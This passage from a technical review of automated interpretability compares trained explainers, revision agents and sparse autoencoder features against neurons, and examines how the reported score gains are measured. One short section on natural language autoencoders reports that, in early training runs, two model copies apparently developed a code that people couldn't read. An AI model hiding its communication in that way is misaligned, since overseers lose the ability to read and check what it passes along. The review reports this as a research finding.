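| Neuronpedia, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0, 49.4 | 55.7, 49.7 | 44.4, 18.8 |
| He and colleagues | 46.1, 54.5 | 58.4, 52.3 | 53.6, 26.6 |

Most of this improvement came from the preference training. The Llama explainer did worse on every measure after imitation alone than after either round of DPO. The first round raised its pass rate by about 20 percentage points on Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test and by 5 on their output test, and the second round raised both further. For one feature, the explanation changed from "references to naval ships and their specifications" to one about shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy. With that change, the share of texts written from the explanation that activated the feature rose from 0% to 100%.

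The measure in the table is very close to the training signal, so it favours the trained explainer. Both reward an explanation that reliably activates the feature, even if it misses most of the feature's other triggers. The training signal also uses only the text that activates the feature most strongly, so an explanation can score well by listing many specific terms when only one of them matters. On the input test, the trained explainer's lead over GPT-5 and Claude was usually smaller, and in one layer of Gemma 2 9B those two models each scored 86.3%, compared with 84.3% for the trained explainer. He and colleagues didn't measure simulation scores or test neurons, so the gains may not apply to either.

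### Does a model explain its own features best?

A model might be especially good at explaining its own features, since it already uses them. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, by researchers at Transluce and MIT, tested this by training several explainers on SAE features from Llama-3.1-8B. Each explainer received a feature's direction in place of a token and learned to reproduce the feature's Neuronpedia explanation. The explainers Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B also needed a matrix to map the direction into their activation space.

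The table shows simulation scores for features held out of training and for whole activations. A whole activation is the complete list of numbers for a token, treated here as a direction.

| Explainer | SAE features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the subject model) | 0.451 | 0.497 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.446 | 0.493 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.427 | 0.469 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.406 | 0.211 |
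| Llama-3.1-70B, matrix untrained at the start | 0.395 | 0.126 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, matrix trained beforehand | 0.452 | 0.338 |
| Existing Neuronpedia explanations | 0.433 | – |

Llama-3.1-8B explained its own features better than Qwen did, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier model with very similar activations, was about as good. Llama-3.1-70B also did about as well on SAE features with a good translation matrix, though not on whole activations. The advantage therefore seems to come from having activations like the subject model's, and being the same model seems to add little. In a smaller experiment on Gemma-2-9B, the instruction-tuned version's explanations matched the existing ones better than Gemma-2-9B's own did, with similarity ratings of 57% and 43%.

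Similar activations also reduce how much training data an explainer needs. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 80% of its final simulation score on SAE features, while Qwen reached only 24% of its final score.

These results apply to explainers that work from a direction. An explainer that works from exemplars gets the same text regardless of which model is doing the explaining. Choi and colleagues' trained Llama started from the same model as their subject, but it was given only exemplars, so its small lead over GPT-4o-mini isn't evidence of special access. The results also may not extend to neurons, since the explainers in early experiments struggled with features from outside the residual stream.

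### Learning from poor explanations

The trained Llama-3.1-8B's explanations scored slightly higher than the Neuronpedia explanations it had learned from. One Neuronpedia explanation described a feature as technical terms about computation, although the feature is active on phrases like "rather than". Llama-3.1-8B correctly described it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts.

Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, found a larger gain of this kind while leaving the model itself unchanged. They trained only a small adapter that transforms the feature's direction $h$ before the model receives it. The simplest useful version is

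$$f(h) = \alpha h + v$$

where $\alpha$ is a single number and $v$ is a vector, which makes 4,097 trained values for an 8B Llama. The vector $v$ is the same for every feature, yet it accounts for about 85% of the improvement in predicting the training explanations, so much of what the adapter learns must be the general form of an explanation.

For features of Llama-3.3-70B, about 70% of the texts written from the best adapter's explanations activated the feature, compared with 50% for the explanations it was trained on. But the adapter produced six candidates per feature, while the 50% comes from using one explanation six times. Choosing among the original and five paraphrases raised the figure to 60%, so the fairer estimate of the gain is about ten points. The adapter's explanations also did better on detection. In the 8B model, they tied with the originals on detection and did somewhat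 better at activating the features.

Pepper and colleagues compare training an explainer on many explanations to fitting a line through noisy data, where the line can be more accurate than the individual points. If the mistakes in different explanations are unrelated, an explainer trained on thousands of explanations will learn what the explanations have in common and average out many of the mistakes. It can't average out a mistake they all share, such as describing only the strongest activations.

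### Describing a whole activation instead of a neuron

At the AI company Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained an explainer without any example explanations of features. One copy of the subject model describes a token's whole activation in a few short paragraphs, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The description earns a higher reward the closer the reconstruction $\hat h$ is to the original $h$. The overall measure is the share of variance explained:

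$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. The two models first learned from summaries of text written by Claude, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The second model plays much the same role as a simulator. But an FVE measures how well a description captures everything the model represents at one token, while a neuron score measures how well an explanation predicts one neuron's activations across many texts. The descriptions also sometimes contain false details, such as a particular king's name when the text mentions only his dynasty.

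The method also shows that training can go badly wrong when a model grades the explanations. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. The two models had apparently developed a code that people couldn't read. Choi and colleagues didn't train their simulator and explainer together in this way, so the risk is smaller, but more rounds of training each model on the other's output could increase it.

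### Can a small trained explainer replace a large prompted one?

For a fixed task, an explainer's training can matter more than its size. An 8B Llama trained on good explanations scored higher on simulation than prompted GPT-4o-mini. He and colleagues' trained explainers, with 8 to 27 billion parameters, did better than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at activating features. The first result is better evidence about neurons, because both explainers were given the same kind of exemplars and a simulator scored their explanations on neurons. The second result involves much stronger competitors, but GPT-5 and Claude were given different information from the trained explainers and weren't trained on the signal used to judge them.

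Pepper and colleagues' larger gains at 70B suggest that size may still help among trained explainers, although the subject model and its features changed along with the explainer. A strong prompted model can also teach a small model, which then writes the millions of explanations that would be too expensive to generate with the teacher.

For GPT-2 XL, the next step requiring the least compute would be to sample 25 explanations per neuron and select the best. This should help most with neurons like L31/N8883, whose exemplars contain a pattern that the explainer only sometimes finds. It can't help when the exemplars leave out most of a neuron's triggers.

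## Does revising explanations against new tests raise their scores?

Exemplars show an explainer where a neuron is active, but they contain few near misses (similar text that leaves it inactive). If a neuron responds only to "don't stop", the explanation "the word 'stop'" still fits every exemplar, and sampling more explanations from the same exemplars may not expose the mistake. A sentence about a bus stop would expose it, and a language model can easily write one.

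Revision raised scores when OpenAI tried it in 2023, but the company's announcement doesn't give the size of the gain. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to an explanation, and the researchers measured the neuron's activations on them and revised the explanation to fit the results. The method suits GPT-4, which tends to write explanations that are too broad, because counterexamples can show where those explanations fail.

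Whether such a revision raises the score depends on the test text. With a perfect simulator and activations of equal strength, a rarely active neuron's score on a large random sample depends on the explanation's precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$r \approx \sqrt{P R}$$

The feature in the earlier example is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Revising its explanation from "the word 'stop'" to "'stop' after 'don't'" gains far more precision than it loses in recall, so the score on random text rises. Under top-and-random scoring, which barely penalises the broad version, the same revision lowers the score even though it makes the explanation more accurate.

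This overly narrow revision is also likely. EleutherAI pointed out that a model writing tests for the "stop" explanation might use only "don't" and never try "won't". Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, choose negative sentences by similarity instead. They found that these close negatives refute explanations more effectively, and that revising explanations of SAE features along a tree improves their quality.

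### Agents that design their own experiments

OpenAI's procedure was a fixed sequence of steps, whereas an agent is a language model that chooses its next experiment after seeing the results of the last one. *FIND* (2023) tested agents on functions with known structure. For example, an agent might try a function on "Japan", "Mexico" and "Peru", look at the outputs, and eventually write a description. *FIND* also tested methods that don't interact with the function, and concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to reliably automate even high-level interpretability tasks by themselves. Agents have improved a lot since then.

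MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, is an agent for explaining vision models. According to Atkinson and Feucht, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, is given a question, such as what a certain neuron responds to, and a set of tools. It can retrieve the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images, edit existing ones, ask for descriptions of images, and log its results for later rounds. If a neuron seems to respond to dogs on grass, for instance, MAIA can remove the grass and measure the activation again.

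Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA's descriptions with those from people who had the same instructions and tools, and with those from MILAN, a 2022 method that describes a neuron in one step. GPT-4 turned each description into seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones. For each description, another copy of GPT-4 picked the seven prompts most likely to activate the neuron and the seven least likely from all 42 prompts. A good description should produce a large difference in activation between the two groups. Because the 42 prompts include some based on the rival descriptions, this test can be harder than one that uses only unrelated prompts as negatives.

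The researchers also built artificial neurons with known correct descriptions. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions of these neurons to MILAN's, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people. The comparison with MILAN doesn't show how much MAIA's experiments helped, because MAIA also used a much stronger model. Artificial neurons built around a clear concept may also be easier to explain than real ones.

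Agents like this are expensive to run on every neuron. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), rerunning MAIA with GPT-4o cost about $65 for 100 neurons in one vision model and $116 for 100 in another. About 10 neurons in the first model and 20 in the second had no description after the first run, so the researchers had to run it again on those. Best-of-k sampling cost Choi and colleagues less than five cents per Llama neuron. Images add to MAIA's cost, so a text-only agent should be cheaper.

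### Splitting an explanation and revising each part

*NeuronScope*, published in January 2026, applies revision to neurons in language models. It collects exemplars from web text and chatbot conversations, and GPT-4o writes long drafts that include every plausible pattern. GPT-4o then splits these drafts into sentences that each state one condition and begin "This neuron activates when". A clustering algorithm groups sentences with similar meanings, using numerical representations from an embedding model. The sentence nearest the centre of each group becomes the starting explanation for one trigger.

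GPT-4o revises each starting explanation for up to five rounds. In each round, it receives the earlier versions ranked by score and writes eight new candidates. A simulator based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and fine-tuned for the task scores the candidates, and the system keeps the best. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, one starting explanation mentioned the plus symbol and its use in Git, a program that tracks changes to code. The revised version describes plus symbols that mark newly added lines in a record of those changes.

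In the revision step, GPT-4o's prompt contains the earlier explanations and their scores, but no exemplars and no information about which tokens the simulator got wrong. Unlike OpenAI's procedure, the system also doesn't run the neuron on newly written text, which could produce a counterexample showing that the neuron ignores "bus stop". GPT-4o's revisions are therefore guesses about what would raise the score.

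Even so, the reported scores rise in every layer tested:

| Model | Layer | Without revision | With revision | Gain | Explanations per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.453 | 0.508 | 0.055 | 5.05 |
| | 10 | 0.334 | 0.390 | 0.056 | 5.53 |
| | 20 | 0.464 | 0.516 | 0.052 | 4.70 |
| | 31 | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.047 | 4.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 0.600 | 0.663 | 0.063 | 2.48 |
| | 9 | 0.539 | 0.620 | 0.081 | 2.49 |
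| | 18 | 0.517 | 0.619 | 0.102 | 2.22 |
| | 25 | 0.452 | 0.550 | 0.098 | 2.32 |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 0.489 | 0.589 | 0.100 | 2.29 |
| | 9 | 0.469 | 0.567 | 0.098 | 2.37 |
| | 18 | 0.461 | 0.562 | 0.101 | 2.26 |
| | 25 | 0.475 | 0.574 | 0.099 | 2.42 |

In the last layer of Gemma, for example, the share of variation that an explanation accounts for rises from about 20% to 30%. To see how many rounds were worthwhile, the researchers tracked five neurons from each of the four Llama layers. Average scores rose steadily at first and had nearly levelled off by the fifth round. The researchers didn't run further rounds, so scores might still rise slowly after that.

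### How much of the gain comes from revision?

The baseline in this table is the same system without its last step, so the comparison isolates that step well. But the step does two things at once: it revises explanations, and it picks the best of up to 40 new candidates. Picking alone can raise scores. Suppose the 40 new versions were all exactly as good as the original, and their scores differed only by chance, with standard deviation $\epsilon$. The best of the 41 would then beat the original by an average of

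$$2.17\,\epsilon$$

A standard deviation of 0.023 would be enough to produce a gain of 0.05, and one of 0.046 would produce 0.10.

Computing the final scores on a separate set of excerpts would remove the part of any gain that is due to chance. *NeuronScope* mentions a validation set but no test set, so it seems to have used the same text to choose explanations and to report their scores. If so, the score could never go down, because the method would keep the original explanation whenever every revision scored worse. The improvement in all 12 layers would then be no evidence that revision helps.

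Much of the gain might disappear on new text. When Choi and colleagues chose the best-scoring of 25 sampled explanations, the chosen explanations scored an average of 0.04 lower on new text. A drop of that size would remove most of the gain in Llama and about 40% of the gain in Qwen. The true drop could be smaller, since 40 rewordings of one explanation probably differ less in score than 25 independent attempts.

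Some of the remaining gain may come from wording that suits the simulator. A revised explanation of neuron 10873 in layer 5 describes parts of compound words in brand and domain names, "specifically to maximize distinctiveness, memorability, and brand identity". The quoted phrase doesn't help a person predict the neuron's activations, but a trained simulator might respond to it. The best control would be to have GPT-4o write 40 rewordings without seeing any scores, then keep the one that scores highest. If it did as well on new text as the revised explanation, the feedback would be adding nothing.

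The scores are also hard to compare with ordinary simulation scores. Under *NeuronScope*'s formulas, each explanation has to predict only the excerpts that belong to its own trigger, which is easier than predicting the whole neuron. With five equal triggers, a perfect description of one trigger scores 1 on its own excerpts but only about 0.45 on all text. However, the system clusters GPT-4o's sentences rather than the excerpts, and the paper doesn't explain how it assigns excerpts to triggers.

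The numbers themselves suggest that something other than five separate descriptions of one neuron is involved. If the predictions from a neuron's explanations are uncorrelated with each other, their scores $r_k$ on the same text must satisfy

$$\sum_k r_k^2 \le 1$$

because together they can't account for more than all the variation. Five explanations that each scored 0.508, as in layer 5 of Llama, would give about 1.3. Averages over many neurons can't settle the matter, but either the explanations overlap or the system tests them on different text.

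A neuron's separate explanations clearly overlap in some cases. One neuron in layer 5 of Llama has an ordinary explanation about US cities such as Corvallis, Pullman and Stillwater, often with a university mentioned nearby. *NeuronScope* replaces it with three: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any town in the world in any language. The third includes most of what the other two describe, so these aren't three separate triggers. Other explanations become extremely specific. One restricts "combo" to two items paired in a video game, which may describe a single exemplar rather than a pattern.

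*NeuronScope* shows such examples side by side with explanations written by Choi and colleagues' method but doesn't score the two against each other. It also studies only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, or 1.4% of a Llama layer. Rarely active neurons might benefit more or less. A direct test of the whole approach would combine a neuron's explanations into one prediction, score it on a random sample, and compare that score with the best single explanation's score on the same sample.

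### Revising after new experiments

*SAGE* (November 2025) runs new experiments on the unit it is explaining. GPT-5 reads ten exemplars of an SAE feature and proposes four hypotheses, including at least one about text that should not activate it. It then writes a test sentence for each hypothesis, and the system measures the feature's activation. Depending on the result, GPT-5 accepts the hypothesis, rejects it, revises it, or keeps it and tries a different sentence. Finally, it combines the accepted hypotheses into one explanation, which can list several triggers.

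For a Qwen3-4B feature, the baseline explanation was English negative contractions with "n't". *SAGE* tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the explanation to "can't". It also found that a Gemma feature for locks in computer code does not activate on "He turned the lock on the door." Exemplars tend to leave out near misses like these.

The evaluation uses two measures. In the generation test, a language model writes sentences from the explanation, and a sentence succeeds if it activates the feature at least half as strongly as the strongest exemplar. The other measure is a simulation score on excerpts with high, medium and low activation. The baseline is Neuronpedia's one-step method, also with GPT-5. Averaged over GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B, the results are:

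| Layer | Successful sentences: Neuronpedia | *SAGE* | Simulation score: Neuronpedia | *SAGE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41% | 70% | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 37% | 70% | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 11 | 26% | 44% | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 23 | 16% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Across all layers, the share of successful sentences rose from 30% to 59%, while the simulation score rose only from 0.64 to 0.71. The generation test closely resembles the experiments *SAGE* uses to revise its explanations, so it favours the revised versions. A precise explanation also helps much more with writing text than with reading it. A model told that a feature responds to land-based habitats may write about forests and never use "terrestrial", the one word that activates the feature. A simulator given the same explanation will probably still predict activation when "terrestrial" appears in an excerpt.

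Each cell in the table averages only 30 features, ten from each model, so differences between layers are unreliable. But the increase in successful sentences is large, appears in every layer of every model, and has a plausible cause. It is better evidence for revision than *NeuronScope*'s gains. Starting with more hypotheses made little difference to the average simulation score, which was 0.648 with five, 0.664 with ten and 0.667 with 15.

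*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) tests each explanation of an SAE feature more thoroughly. Its system, InterpAgent, writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs all 24 through the subject model, and ranks the explanations on seven measures. It then revises the explanations up to four times to address the weakest results. The baseline is an explanation that the same language model writes in one step.

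| Explainer | Features | Original ranked best | One of the revisions ranked best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that revision consistently improves explanations. The win rates don't establish this, because each original is compared with up to four revisions. If all five were equally good and their ranks varied independently, a revision would come first 80% of the time. If the revisions were near copies that always ranked together, the figure would be closer to 50%. Gemini's and Claude's results could therefore occur without any improvement, though they don't rule it out.

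GPT-4o mini's results support revision less than they appear to. In the largest run, with 1,500 features, the original explanation ranked best for 39% of features, compared with 9% for the first revision and 16 to 18% for each later one. A user who had to choose one round in advance would therefore have done best with the original. Comparing only the original and the final revision on fresh tests would give a much clearer answer for all three models.

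The ranking is also noisy. For a feature that responds to informal French, the original explanation mentioned technology and troubleshooting but missed the language, which all four revisions correctly added. But two of those revisions got opposite results on one measure, although they describe nearly the same thing, colloquial French in discussions of technology and troubleshooting. The texts that should activate the feature averaged 2.24 standard deviations above the controls with one revision and 0.72 below with the other.

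One of the seven measures seems to reward the wrong answer. A judge is given an activating text with one or two random tokens marked and must say whether the explanation makes those tokens responsible for the activation. Each yes earns credit, but because the tokens are random, the judge should usually answer no if the explanation is precise.

Revision can also make explanations worse. Another feature had competing explanations about computer code and medical research. The revisions shifted to pharmacology, geometry and Spanish word forms, and all ranked below both starting explanations. InterpAgent handled this reasonably well by flagging the feature as polysemantic instead of choosing one explanation.

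With GPT-4o mini, InterpAgent uses 13 model calls and about 17,000 tokens per feature, while the original uses one call and 727 tokens. InterpAgent costs 34 times as much, though still only $0.006 per feature. The same money would buy 34 independent explanations, so the best of 34 would be a fairer baseline than a single attempt. Neither Marin-Llobet and Ferrando nor *SAGE* makes that comparison.

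### A clearer measure of what revision contributes

For vision models, *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) measured how often revision finds a better label than the ones it starts with. The system starts with ten labels from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. Five are the labels whose images activate the neuron most, and five are random. In each of ten rounds, Llama 3.1 8B receives the labels tried so far with their scores and generates a new one. An image generator makes five pictures of the new label, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the label's score. A final step generates a more general label that covers the best three.

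For one neuron, the starting labels included "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the system found that "weightlifting" activated it more strongly. On average, Llama's proposals supplied the winning label for 25% of neurons. For the other 75%, Llama found nothing better than the starting labels after ten rounds and a summary. When Zaigrajew and colleagues doubled the number of rounds, scores rose quickly for five or six rounds, improved steadily until about the fifteenth, and then levelled off.

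The final labels from Zaigrajew and colleagues' system scored higher than those from three other methods on the main test, which measures the chance that an image made from the label activates the neuron more than a reference image does. The system averaged 0.95, compared with 0.84, 0.82 and 0.76 for the others. But the test used the same image generator as the system. When the researchers gave the system a different generator, its score fell but stayed above the others.

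They also measured the correlation between a neuron's activations on real images and how well each image matches the label, a check that uses no generated images. The system still came first overall, but its lead over DnD, a one-pass method that also uses a language model, was small (0.047 compared with 0.041). DnD did better on both models trained to recognise places, and a bug lowered DnD's results on two of the other models. Much of the system's lead on the main test may therefore come from its search for labels that fit a neuron's strongest activations.

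The search also depends on its starting labels. It failed to find one feature related to graduation clothing because none of those labels was close to that topic. For a neuron with several triggers, the search may keep improving the label for one and never explore the others.

### Do later layers gain more than early ones?

If later neurons score lower because their explanations leave out more conditions, revision should help those neurons most. In *NeuronScope*, this happened only in Gemma, where the score difference between the earliest and latest layers tested shrank from 0.148 to 0.113. The difference grew slightly in Llama, from 0.089 to 0.097, and stayed at about 0.015 in Qwen. Revision raised scores at every depth in all three models but left most of the differences between layers in place.

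*SAGE* reports mixed results for SAE features. From layer 3 to layer 23, the difference in simulation score grew from about 0.06 to 0.11, while the difference in successful sentences shrank from 25 to 20 percentage points. Neither change means much with so few features. Relative depth also varies between models, since layer 23 is the last in GPT-OSS-20B but only about two thirds of the way through Qwen3-4B.

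Selection by chance would produce a similar gain at every depth, since luck doesn't depend on the layer. The limited feedback in *NeuronScope* could also explain the similar gains. If a late neuron responds to "the" only in British writing, a list of scores won't show this, but pairs of sentences that differ only in spelling might. Revision based on such experiments could still help later layers more, but nobody seems to have tested this on a large sample of neurons.

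There is even less evidence about larger subject models. *NeuronScope*'s gains were smallest in Llama-3.1-8B, the largest of its three models, but size may not be the reason, because the models come from different families and Llama's neurons had about twice as many explanations each as the other models' neurons. There are no published results for any of these systems on GPT-2 XL. If revision added 0.05 to 0.10 to GPT-2 XL's average score of 0.151, the average explanation would account for 4 to 6% of its neuron's variation instead of about 2%.

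## Do scores rise when something other than a single neuron is explained?

Better explainers, repeated sampling and revision are all ways to improve explanations of single neurons. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, even a perfect explainer can only list them. Another option is to explain a different unit, such as a combination of neurons. If models store concepts in combinations, as they would under superposition, some combinations should respond to just one thing and be easier to describe.

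### Searching for explainable directions

Researchers call a weighted combination of neurons a direction. Its activation on token $i$ is

$$u_i = v \cdot a_i$$

where $a_i$ now lists the activations of every neuron in the layer on that token, and $v$ lists the neurons' weights. A single neuron is a direction with a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for all the others.

Bills and colleagues looked for directions with high simulation scores. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, the search works like this:

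1. Start with a random direction.
2. Treat it like a neuron: have the explainer write an explanation and the simulator predict the direction's activations.
3. Hold the predicted activations fixed, and adjust the weights to raise their correlation with the real ones.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new direction.

Holding the predictions fixed makes the third step easy because the correlation is then a smooth function of the weights, and its gradient shows how to adjust each weight to raise the correlation. Otherwise, the researchers would have to work out how a small change in the weights affects GPT-4's explanation and the predictions based on it.

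In layer 10, the directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The explanations therefore account for about 52% of the variation in a direction's activations, compared with 2% for a neuron. Roughly 98.5% of neurons score below 0.718.

The search has a lot of freedom, which could account for some of this gain. With the predictions fixed, finding the best direction amounts to fitting a linear regression that predicts the simulator's output from the layer's neurons. If a regression has $p$ weights and $n$ tokens to fit, it typically reaches a correlation of about

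$$\sqrt{p/n}$$

even when the predictions have nothing to do with the neurons. With 3,072 neurons (one layer of GPT-2 small) and 30,720 tokens, that is 0.32. A search that takes only a few small steps would overfit less, but the final score should still come from text that the search hasn't used. Atkinson and Feucht don't say whether it did.

Even on new text, a high score wouldn't show that the model uses the direction. Suppose several hundred neurons are each slightly more active on French text. The search could combine them into a direction that tracks French very well, even if no later layer combines them that way. A better test is to change the direction's activation and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies.

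### SAE features compared with neurons

SAE features are also directions, but the SAE learns them without using explanations, so its training doesn't select for high explanation scores. Together, the features also have to account for most of the activity the SAE learned them from.

An early comparison, *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* (2023), applied OpenAI's method to one MLP layer of Pythia-70M. SAE features scored higher than neurons, random directions, and directions found by two standard statistical methods, PCA and ICA. Only about the first 30 of the 2,048 PCA directions tended to be easy to explain.

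An SAE feature also has a threshold, so it is active only when the activation along its direction is high enough. This removes a lot of weak noise and could have given the features an unfair advantage. But the features still beat neurons under top-and-random scoring without the threshold, and adding a similar threshold to random directions made no noticeable difference, so the choice of direction seems to matter. The threshold matters too, since without it the explanations were almost useless for predicting activations in random excerpts.

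In the residual stream, SAE features appeared to score no better than individual coordinates under top-and-random scoring, although they scored better on the top excerpts alone and on the random excerpts alone. When the two are mixed, the score also depends on how well an explanation separates top excerpts from random ones. An explanation such as "numeric values" does this well for coordinates that stay high throughout an excerpt full of numbers.

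*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compared features and neurons in much larger models, counting only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token as active. The table gives median scores:

| Unit | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 9B** | | |
| SAE with 131,000 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| SAE with 16,000 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Neurons, top 32 per token | 0.62 | 0.59 |
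| Neurons, top 256 per token | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | |
| SAE on the residual stream | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| SAE on MLP outputs | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Neurons, top 32 per token | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Neurons, top 256 per token | 0.54 | 0.53 |

Making neurons sparser raises their scores slightly in Gemma and hardly at all in Llama. Location also doesn't explain why SAE features score higher than neurons, because in Llama, features from the SAE on MLP outputs score almost as high as those from the SAE on the residual stream.

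However, the comparison doesn't fully match neurons and SAE features for sparsity. Fewer than 60 of the 262,000 features in the Llama SAEs are active on a typical token, so the average feature is active on at most about one token in 4,400. With 32 of a layer's 14,336 neurons counted as active, the average neuron is active on one token in 448. Neurons would be about as sparse as features if only the top three were counted. Reducing the count from 256 to 32 raised scores by no more than 0.03, so reducing it from 32 to three probably wouldn't close a gap of 0.14 or more.

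Llama's neurons look much worse here than in Choi and colleagues' work, where their average simulation score was 0.61. One likely reason is that Choi and colleagues tested explanations mostly on the excerpts that activated each neuron most strongly, while the scores in the table cover every level of activity that counts as active. A neuron may respond to one clear thing when it is most active and to many things when it is less active. Choi and colleagues sometimes found that a behaviour they wanted to understand depended on this weaker activity.

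There is also some evidence that SAE features do more in the model than arbitrary directions do. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* amplified a feature while the model wrote text, then measured how much more likely the explanation $z$ seemed to a language model that read the result:

$$S = \text{average of } \log p(z \mid \text{amplified text}) - \text{average of } \log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})$$

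The explanations for this test described the feature's effect on the output. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, trained features scored higher than features from an SAE with random weights. The researchers had adjusted the amplification so that both kinds of feature changed the model's predictions by the same amount. Scores for trained features rose in later layers, while random features had no describable effect at any depth. OpenAI's explainable directions would need a similar test.

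### What SAEs cost and what they leave out

Writing the explanations is fairly cheap, at $200 per million features according to the same paper. But researchers first have to train an SAE for each layer they want to study, and SAEs can be very large. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes one with 16 million features for GPT-4. To follow a model through its training, researchers also need SAEs that fit it at each stage.

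Some of the features are hard to explain because they are almost never active. In the Gemma SAEs with 131,000 features, an average of 15% of a layer's features were never active in 10 million tokens of web text, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. The share of features that are never active depends largely on the text. It fell to 5% with excerpts as long as those used to train the SAEs, and to 1% with text closer to the training data.

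A more serious problem is that an SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly. The part it misses has no features and therefore no explanations, so it doesn't affect the average score. If the features' contributions are roughly uncorrelated with each other and with the missing part, and so are the errors in the predictions, the share of the activations' variation that the explanations account for is about

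$$F \times \overline{r^2}$$

where $F$ is the share that the SAE reconstructs and $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared simulation score, with larger contributions counting for more. For neurons, $F$ is 1. With invented numbers, an SAE that reconstructs 80% of the variation and whose explanations all score 0.7 accounts for 39%, about the same as neurons whose explanations all score 0.62. SAE features would probably still win easily in GPT-2 XL, where neuron explanations score so low.

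SAE features can also have problems. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one concept among several narrower features. In absorption, a general feature is inactive in some cases because a more specific feature already represents them. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might be active on most such words but not on "short", which has its own feature. The explanation "words that begin with S" would then be slightly wrong, and a correct one would have to list the exceptions.

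### Training a model with simpler neurons

Researchers can also change how they train a model instead of finding new units in a finished one. Bills and colleagues report that explanation scores improved when they trained models with different activation functions (the curve $g$ that a neuron applies to its weighted sum), including a sparse one, though OpenAI's announcement gives no figures. Sparse activity wouldn't guarantee simple neurons, because a model can still save space by using the same neuron for several concepts that never occur together.

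Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, make neurons compete during training. The model processes each text twice, once normally and once with only the $k$ most relevant neurons and attention units switched on. Extra weights, learned at the same time, determine which ones stay on. Training minimises the sum of the two prediction errors, so the model must predict well both with and without the restriction. The researchers then remove the extra weights, leaving an ordinary transformer.

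They used GPT-4o mini to explain and score every neuron in one such model, with $k=2$, and in a model trained normally. The average score was 0.46 in the $k=2$ model and 0.41 in the normal one, or about 21% and 17% of the variation. The $k=2$ model was worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, was 6.66, compared with 5.73 for the normal model.

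This is a small gain for a 16% increase in perplexity. With only one model of each kind, some of the gain could be chance variation between training runs. Both models have only about 3 million parameters and learned from simple stories written in a young child's vocabulary, which may be why even the ordinary one scored well above GPT-2 XL. Ferrao and colleagues don't know whether the method would work in much larger models.

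A related approach makes the connections between neurons sparse instead of their activity. In weight-sparse transformers, most weights are zero, so each neuron is connected to only a few others. The main evidence for this approach is a 2025 finding by OpenAI researchers that the parts of the model responsible for simple tasks are small enough for people to trace. That should make neurons easier to understand from their connections, but the finding doesn't measure how well a one-sentence explanation predicts their activations.

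None of these methods helps with an existing model, and a developer would have to accept any loss in performance. SAEs have a large practical advantage because they leave the model unchanged.

### The case for keeping neurons

Choi and colleagues chose to explain neurons because they found the descriptions useful for understanding Llama without the expense of training SAEs. They also think that neurons that mix concepts could help explain a model's mistakes. For example, some neurons described as responding to the Bible were active on unrelated text. If a model makes an error because two concepts share a neuron, an SAE that separates the concepts could hide the cause.

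The strongest evidence for neurons comes from Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. A circuit is a small part of a model that produces a particular behaviour. They looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". To test a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained:

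$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}$$

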